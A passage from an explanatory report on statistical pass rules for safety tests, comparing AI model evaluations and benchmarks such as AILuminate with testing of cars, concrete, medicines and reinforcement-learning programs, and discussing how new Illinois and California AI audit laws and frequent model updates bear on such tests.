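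The bell-curve assumption is also a problem at low rates. On a bell curve, an event with a probability of one in a billion lies six standard deviations from the mean. A few thousand altered pictures can show that the middle of the distribution looks like a bell curve, but hardly any of them will fall that far out. RoMA's estimates differed from exact calculations on small networks by less than 1%, which is encouraging for a limit of 10% but very weak evidence of accuracy at a limit of one in a billion.

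The method also starts from pictures that the system classifies correctly. A pedestrian whom the system misses in the original picture isn't counted in the average, so a developer would need a separate test for such misses. Levy and Perl make clear that the method doesn't cover deliberate attacks either.

For language models, the assumption of a bell curve often fails. When researchers introduced random typing errors into sentences, RoMA's estimates were still close to the true rates (94.44% against 94.61% in one case), but the formal guarantee doesn't apply without the bell curve. Levy and Perl suggest limiting the certificate to kinds of variation that meet the assumption, such as replacing words with similar ones. That could produce a valid certificate that doesn't cover typing errors, which users will keep making.

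The proposal's braking example doesn't include results from a real system, so the first stage is more convincing than the second. A regulator could adopt the first stage with a different test. For a moderate limit such as 1%, 459 independent trials with no failures would be enough.

### Grades relative to other models

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks, defines most of its safety grades relative to a reference system instead of setting a fixed acceptable failure rate. Its AILuminate test, launched in December 2024, sends a chatbot 12,000 hidden prompts in 12 categories of hazard and compares the chatbot's share of unsafe answers with that of the reference system, which is based on two openly available models. A chatbot is rated "Very Good" if its share is less than 0.5 times the reference share, "Good" from 0.5 to 1.5 times, "Fair" up to three times, and "Poor" above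 that. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed limit, at under 0.1% unsafe answers.

With a relative grade, much of the error from an overly strict automatic grader cancels out, because the grader will probably be too strict with the reference models too. But the grade also depends on how safe the reference models are. If they give unsafe answers to 2% of prompts, a chatbot with a rate of 2.5% is "Good". If MLCommons switched to reference models with a rate of 1%, the same chatbot would be "Fair", even though it was no less safe than before. And if all available models were unsafe, an unsafe chatbot could still be "Good".

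Under the fixed limit, a chatbot tested on 12,000 prompts is graded "Excellent" if it gives fewer than 12 unsafe answers. If the prompts were independent, a chatbot that gives unsafe answers at a true rate of exactly 0.1% would get this grade 46% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, MLCommons would have to allow no more than six unsafe answers.

### Whether to fix a number

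The main argument for a fixed number is that it commits the developer before the result is known. Because Anthropic had set a limit of 0.6, a score of 0.604 meant the company had to explain why it was releasing the model under the same safeguards as before.

Such a commitment is weak if the company can withdraw it, as xAI did. But anyone can see the withdrawal by comparing the two versions of the framework. Levy and Perl's proposal would go further by removing the developer's control over the number.

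A fixed number also lets outsiders check a decision, but only if the developer publishes how it counts runs. Depending on the method, "fewer than one in 20" can mean at most nine answered queries in 200 or at most four. On Anthropic's biology questions, the same results score 0.81 when the best answer counts and 0.45 when the answers are averaged.

Fixed numeric limits can suggest more precision than the tests have. Opus 4.5 exceeded one limit by 0.004 and fell short of another by 0.03. If the standard error of the research score were 0.02, a model with a true score of 0.59 would reach at least 0.604 in about a quarter of tests. A score that close to a limit shouldn't be the sole basis for a decision. This is a reason to publish the uncertainty and leave a grey zone between two limits, as Anthropic did in its weapons-planning trial. Replacing the number with a phrase such as "dramatic acceleration"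 would leave the uncertainty in place and make it harder for readers to see how close the model came to the limit.

Saturation is the more serious objection. A strength limit for concrete stays useful for decades, but Anthropic's research test went from comfortably ruling out the capability it measures to being unable to rule it out in six months. AISI likewise expects that simulated networks without defenders will soon be too easy to distinguish between the most capable models. Developers can write harder tests, but a test of work that takes a person weeks costs far more to build and to run repeatedly, so developers run fewer trials just as the decision becomes more important.

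Until a harder test is ready, an old limit can still show, without a long investigation, that a weaker model is safe to release. Nearly all of the strongest models will exceed the limit, so it no longer separates those that need extra safeguards from those that don't.

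## Pass rates, test counts and costs compared

The next table applies six pass rules to two imaginary systems with independent runs, one that fails 1% of them and one that fails 5%. The fourth column gives the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate of a system that only just passes. The last column gives the highest failure rate at which a system would still pass 95% of the time.

| Pass rule | System that fails 1% of runs passes | System that fails 5% of runs passes | Failure rates excluded by a pass | Failure rate needed to pass 95% of the time |
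|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run, which must pass | 0.99 | 0.95 | above 95% | 5% |
| All of 5 | 0.95 | 0.77 | above 45% | 1.0% |
| All of 40 | 0.67 | 0.13 | above 7.2% | 0.13% |
| At least 5 of 7 | over 0.999 | 0.996 | above 66% | 12.9% |
| At least 1 of 5 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 | above 99% | 55% |
| All of 299 | 0.05 | under 0.001 | above 1.0% | 0.017% |

Requiring five clean runs hardly separates the two systems, and the five-of-seven rule passes both almost every time. Requiring forty clean runs separates them better, but the 1% system would fail a third of the time. The 299-run test rejects the 1% system 95% of the time, because 1% is the rate it is meant to exclude.

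None of the six rules suits a buyer who wants to accept the 1% system and reject the 5% system. A test of 181 runs that allows up to four failures would suit this buyer, because the 1% system passes it 96% of the time and the 5% system passes it 5% of the time.

### The margin hidden in a zero-failure test

To have a 95% chance of passing the 299-run test, a system must fail no more than about once in 5,800 runs (0.017%). That rate is about 1/58 of the 1% failure rate that a pass supports.

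A longer test doesn't change this factor. When failures are rare, a system with failure rate *p* has a probability of about e^(−*np*) of completing *n* runs without a failure. That probability is 5% when *np* is 3.0 and 95% when *np* is 0.051, so the two failure rates differ by a factor of 58 whether *n* is 299 or three million. The factor shrinks only if the test allows some failures. All the tests in the next table support the same claim, that the failure rate is below 1% at 95% confidence.

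| Failures allowed | Runs | Failure rate needed to pass 95% of the time | Times better than the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 0.017% | 58 |
| 1 | 473 | 0.075% | 13 |
| 2 | 628 | 0.13% | 7.7 |
| 5 | 1,049 | 0.25% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 1,693 | 0.36% | 2.7 |

Allowing the first failure reduces the margin most, from 58 to 13, and takes 174 more runs. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 runs, one-tenth of the claimed rate, has a 26% chance of failing the 299-run test and a less than 0.1% chance of failing the 1,049-run test.

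Whether the longer test is worth it depends on the price of a run. Going from 299 runs to 1,049 costs $750,000 if each run destroys a $1,000 armour plate, and $75 if each run is a ten-cent prompt. The plate maker may prefer to improve the plate rather than pay for the longer test. The AI developer has little reason to choose the short test, unless experts have to write or grade the prompts. The longer test also gives the maker less reason to do better than the limit, as the Army's newer helmet test does.

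### Test counts near the limit

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to control something, such as a robot or a mobile network's antennas. A supplier may deliver the trained program without revealing how it works, so the buyer can only run it and count failures. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, propose an acceptance test for this situation. A run fails if the program misses its goal or exceeds a budget for safety violations. To show with 90% confidence that at most 5% of runs fail, the buyer needs this many:

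| Failures observed | Runs needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 184 | 2.7% |
| 20 | 538 | 3.7% |
| 50 | 1,202 | 4.2% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

The number of runs needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the true failure rate and the limit, so halving the gap quadruples the number of runs. A program with a true failure rate of 4.4% has only about an even chance of passing with 2,275 runs, and would need more than 10,000 for a 95% chance.

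In one of GS and colleagues' simulations, a program steering a car was tested over 10,000 runs at each of nine noise levels. With no noise, it failed 4.60% of runs and was rejected because its upper bound was 5.10%. With some noise added to its actions, it failed 4.44% of runs and passed with a bound of 4.93%. The noise probably didn't help, since a difference of 0.16 percentage points is well within chance, and the two bounds happened to fall on either side of the limit. The bounds are also higher than they would be for a single test, because GS and colleagues split the permitted error among the nine conditions. Tested on its own, the 4.60% result would have had a 90% bound of about 4.9% and passed.

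They suggest saving runs by extending a test only while a pass still looks possible. This is safe if the buyer uses early results only to give up on the program. If the buyer also accepts the program as soon as the results match a row of the full table, the program gets several chances to pass, as under Tal and colleagues' rules. With checks after 45, 77 and 105 runs, a program that fails exactly 5% of runs passes 18% of the time instead of 10%.

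The definition of a failure can matter more than any of this. For a simulated ant-like robot under one kind of noise, raising the safety budget from 50 to 100 lowered the average upper bound on the failure probability from 38% to 3%, with no change to the program.

### Who runs the tests

The next table compares who runs the tests that decide whether a product is acceptable, and what a failure leads to.

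| Product | Who runs the tests | Who pays | Usual result of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars in the United States | The maker; the regulator checks some models after they go on sale | The maker, and taxpayers for the checks | Recall |
| Cars in Europe | An approval authority or a laboratory it appoints, before sale | The maker | No approval until the maker fixes the fault |
| Concrete | A laboratory, for each job | Usually the building's owner | Stronger later batches, or an investigation |
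| Medicines | The maker's laboratory, for each batch | The maker | Investigation, then often a rejected batch |
| AI models | Mostly the developer, before release | The developer | More safeguards, a delay or an explanation |

American carmakers and AI developers both test their own products, but a carmaker has to meet NHTSA's published limit in a test NHTSA can repeat. An AI developer usually chooses the test, the number of runs and the limit, and decides how much of the result to publish.

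A spot check mainly catches products that fail often. If NHTSA makes one run in each of 40 conditions, it has an 87% chance of catching a car that fails 5% of runs, but only a 4% chance of catching one that fails once in 1,000. For cars in between, NHTSA has to rely mostly on the maker's own testing, and the threat of a recall gives the maker a reason to test properly.

European authorities decide whether to approve a type of car before it is sold, when a fault is cheaper to fix. But they test only a few examples of each type, so the results are evidence about the design and can't show that the factory will build every later car to the same standard. The authorities therefore also check production.

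Batch testing needs a lower producer's risk (the chance that a good product fails) than type approval does, because the maker takes that risk with every batch rather than once. At a 5% risk, a drug maker with 1,000 good batches a year would reject about 50 of them. This is one reason ACI's formulas limit the chance of failing each criterion to about 1%.

### Outside audits of AI developers

Several new American rules bring in outsiders to check AI developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that earlier laws in California, New York and the European Union mostly rely on developers to assess and disclose their own risks. From 2028, Illinois will also require developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year.

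Under the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an audit checks whether a developer has "substantially complied" with the law's requirements, which include following its own published safety framework. The bill's section on frameworks and audits sets no pass rule, number of runs or confidence level, and the developer defines its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A developer whose framework committed it to one run of 50 prompts could therefore get a clean audit if it had made that run and met the other requirements.

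TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. Both may be right, because an experienced firm can check whether a developer kept its promises but has no agreed figure for how many harmful answers are too many.

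According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a California law sets up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, only registered auditors may audit compliance with the state's AI laws, and they must be independent of the company and sign their reports. The digest contains no statistical criteria. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* adds that neither this law nor its companion, SB 813, requires a developer to get an audit, though having one may reduce the developer's liability. An executive order has since moved some of the deadlines forward by about a year.

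The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly to agree on standards, so they may yet write a pass rule for themselves.

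So none of the three sets a statistical pass rule. An auditor could still do a lot to check how developers count their results. Kaur's calculations show that a few hundred prompts of the auditor's own, with no failures, would be weak evidence about rare harms. The developer's records could be more useful, because they may show how many runs it made, which ones it left out, and whether it chose the limit before or after seeing the results. The Illinois bill gives auditors access to the materials they reasonably need.

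### What a failure costs

The consequences of failing a test determine how sure a maker wants to be of passing. A concrete producer can accept a 1% risk of failing each test, because the concrete often stays in place after a low result. A carmaker will want a much lower risk, because a recall covers every car of the model already sold.

Under a zero-failure rule, a maker has to cut its failure rate by four-fifths, from 0.017% to 0.0034%, to raise its chance of passing 299 runs from 95% to 99%. If the rule allows five failures in 1,049 runs, the same improvement takes a cut of about a third, from 0.25% to 0.17%. A regulator that combines severe penalties with a zero-failure rule therefore requires a failure rate far below its stated limit. It may want that for a car that could hit a pedestrian, but it should know how far below the limit makers have to go.

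An AI developer that fails its own test mostly decides what happens next. Delaying a release costs it revenue, so it has a reason to look for another explanation of a bad result, as Barr did with its tablets. The Illinois law changes this only in part. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest to which the audit duty applies, these are 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue. Developers face these penalties for breaking the law, for instance by ignoring their published framework, but a bad test score doesn't break the law.

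### After the product changes

A test result is evidence about the version tested. Cars keep the same brakes for years, and a concrete producer can use its last 30 tests to set a target for the next batch as long as the recipe stays the same. But AI developers may change a model several times a year, and if earlier results no longer count after a change, the developer has to start testing over.

A developer who updates a model every month and repeats the 299-run test each time needs about 3,600 runs a year for each kind of harm, which is affordable if software does the grading. The bigger problem is the repeated risk of failure, because a model that fails once in 1,000 runs has a 74% chance of passing each month but only a 3% chance of passing all twelve tests. A test that allows five failures in 1,049 runs raises the chance of passing all twelve to 99%, but takes about 12,600 runs a year.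 Frequent updates therefore make the case for allowing some failures much stronger, at least where single failures do little harm.

Keeping all the earlier runs would mean less testing but, as with Waymo's miles, assumes that no update does damage. A developer with a record of how often its updates go wrong has a middle option, which is to do enough new runs to make a bad update unlikely. Suppose one update in ten is bad and the old version failed once in 1,000 runs. If a bad update raises the failure rate to 5%, 48 clean runs are enough to lower the probability of a bad update from 10% to 1%. If it raises the rate only to 0.5%, the developer needs about 600 clean runs, more than the 299 in the original test. A short test after each update can therefore catch only large increases in the failure rate.

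A developer should also compare the new version with the old one, not only with the limit. If the old version gave two harmful answers to 2,000 prompts and the new one gives twelve, the new version still passes a test for a 1% limit, because its upper bound is 0.97%. But if the two versions were equally safe, a split at least this uneven against the new one would occur less than 1% of the time. The update has very probably made the model worse, which a pass-or-fail verdict alone would not show.

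The Illinois law requires a new transparency report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" model. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, the developer's framework covers how it decides that a modification is large enough to need a new review. A developer could base this on test results, such as a significant rise in harmful answers, or on something easier to control, such as the amount of extra training. The audit is annual, so a company that updates its model every month could release twelve versions between audits.
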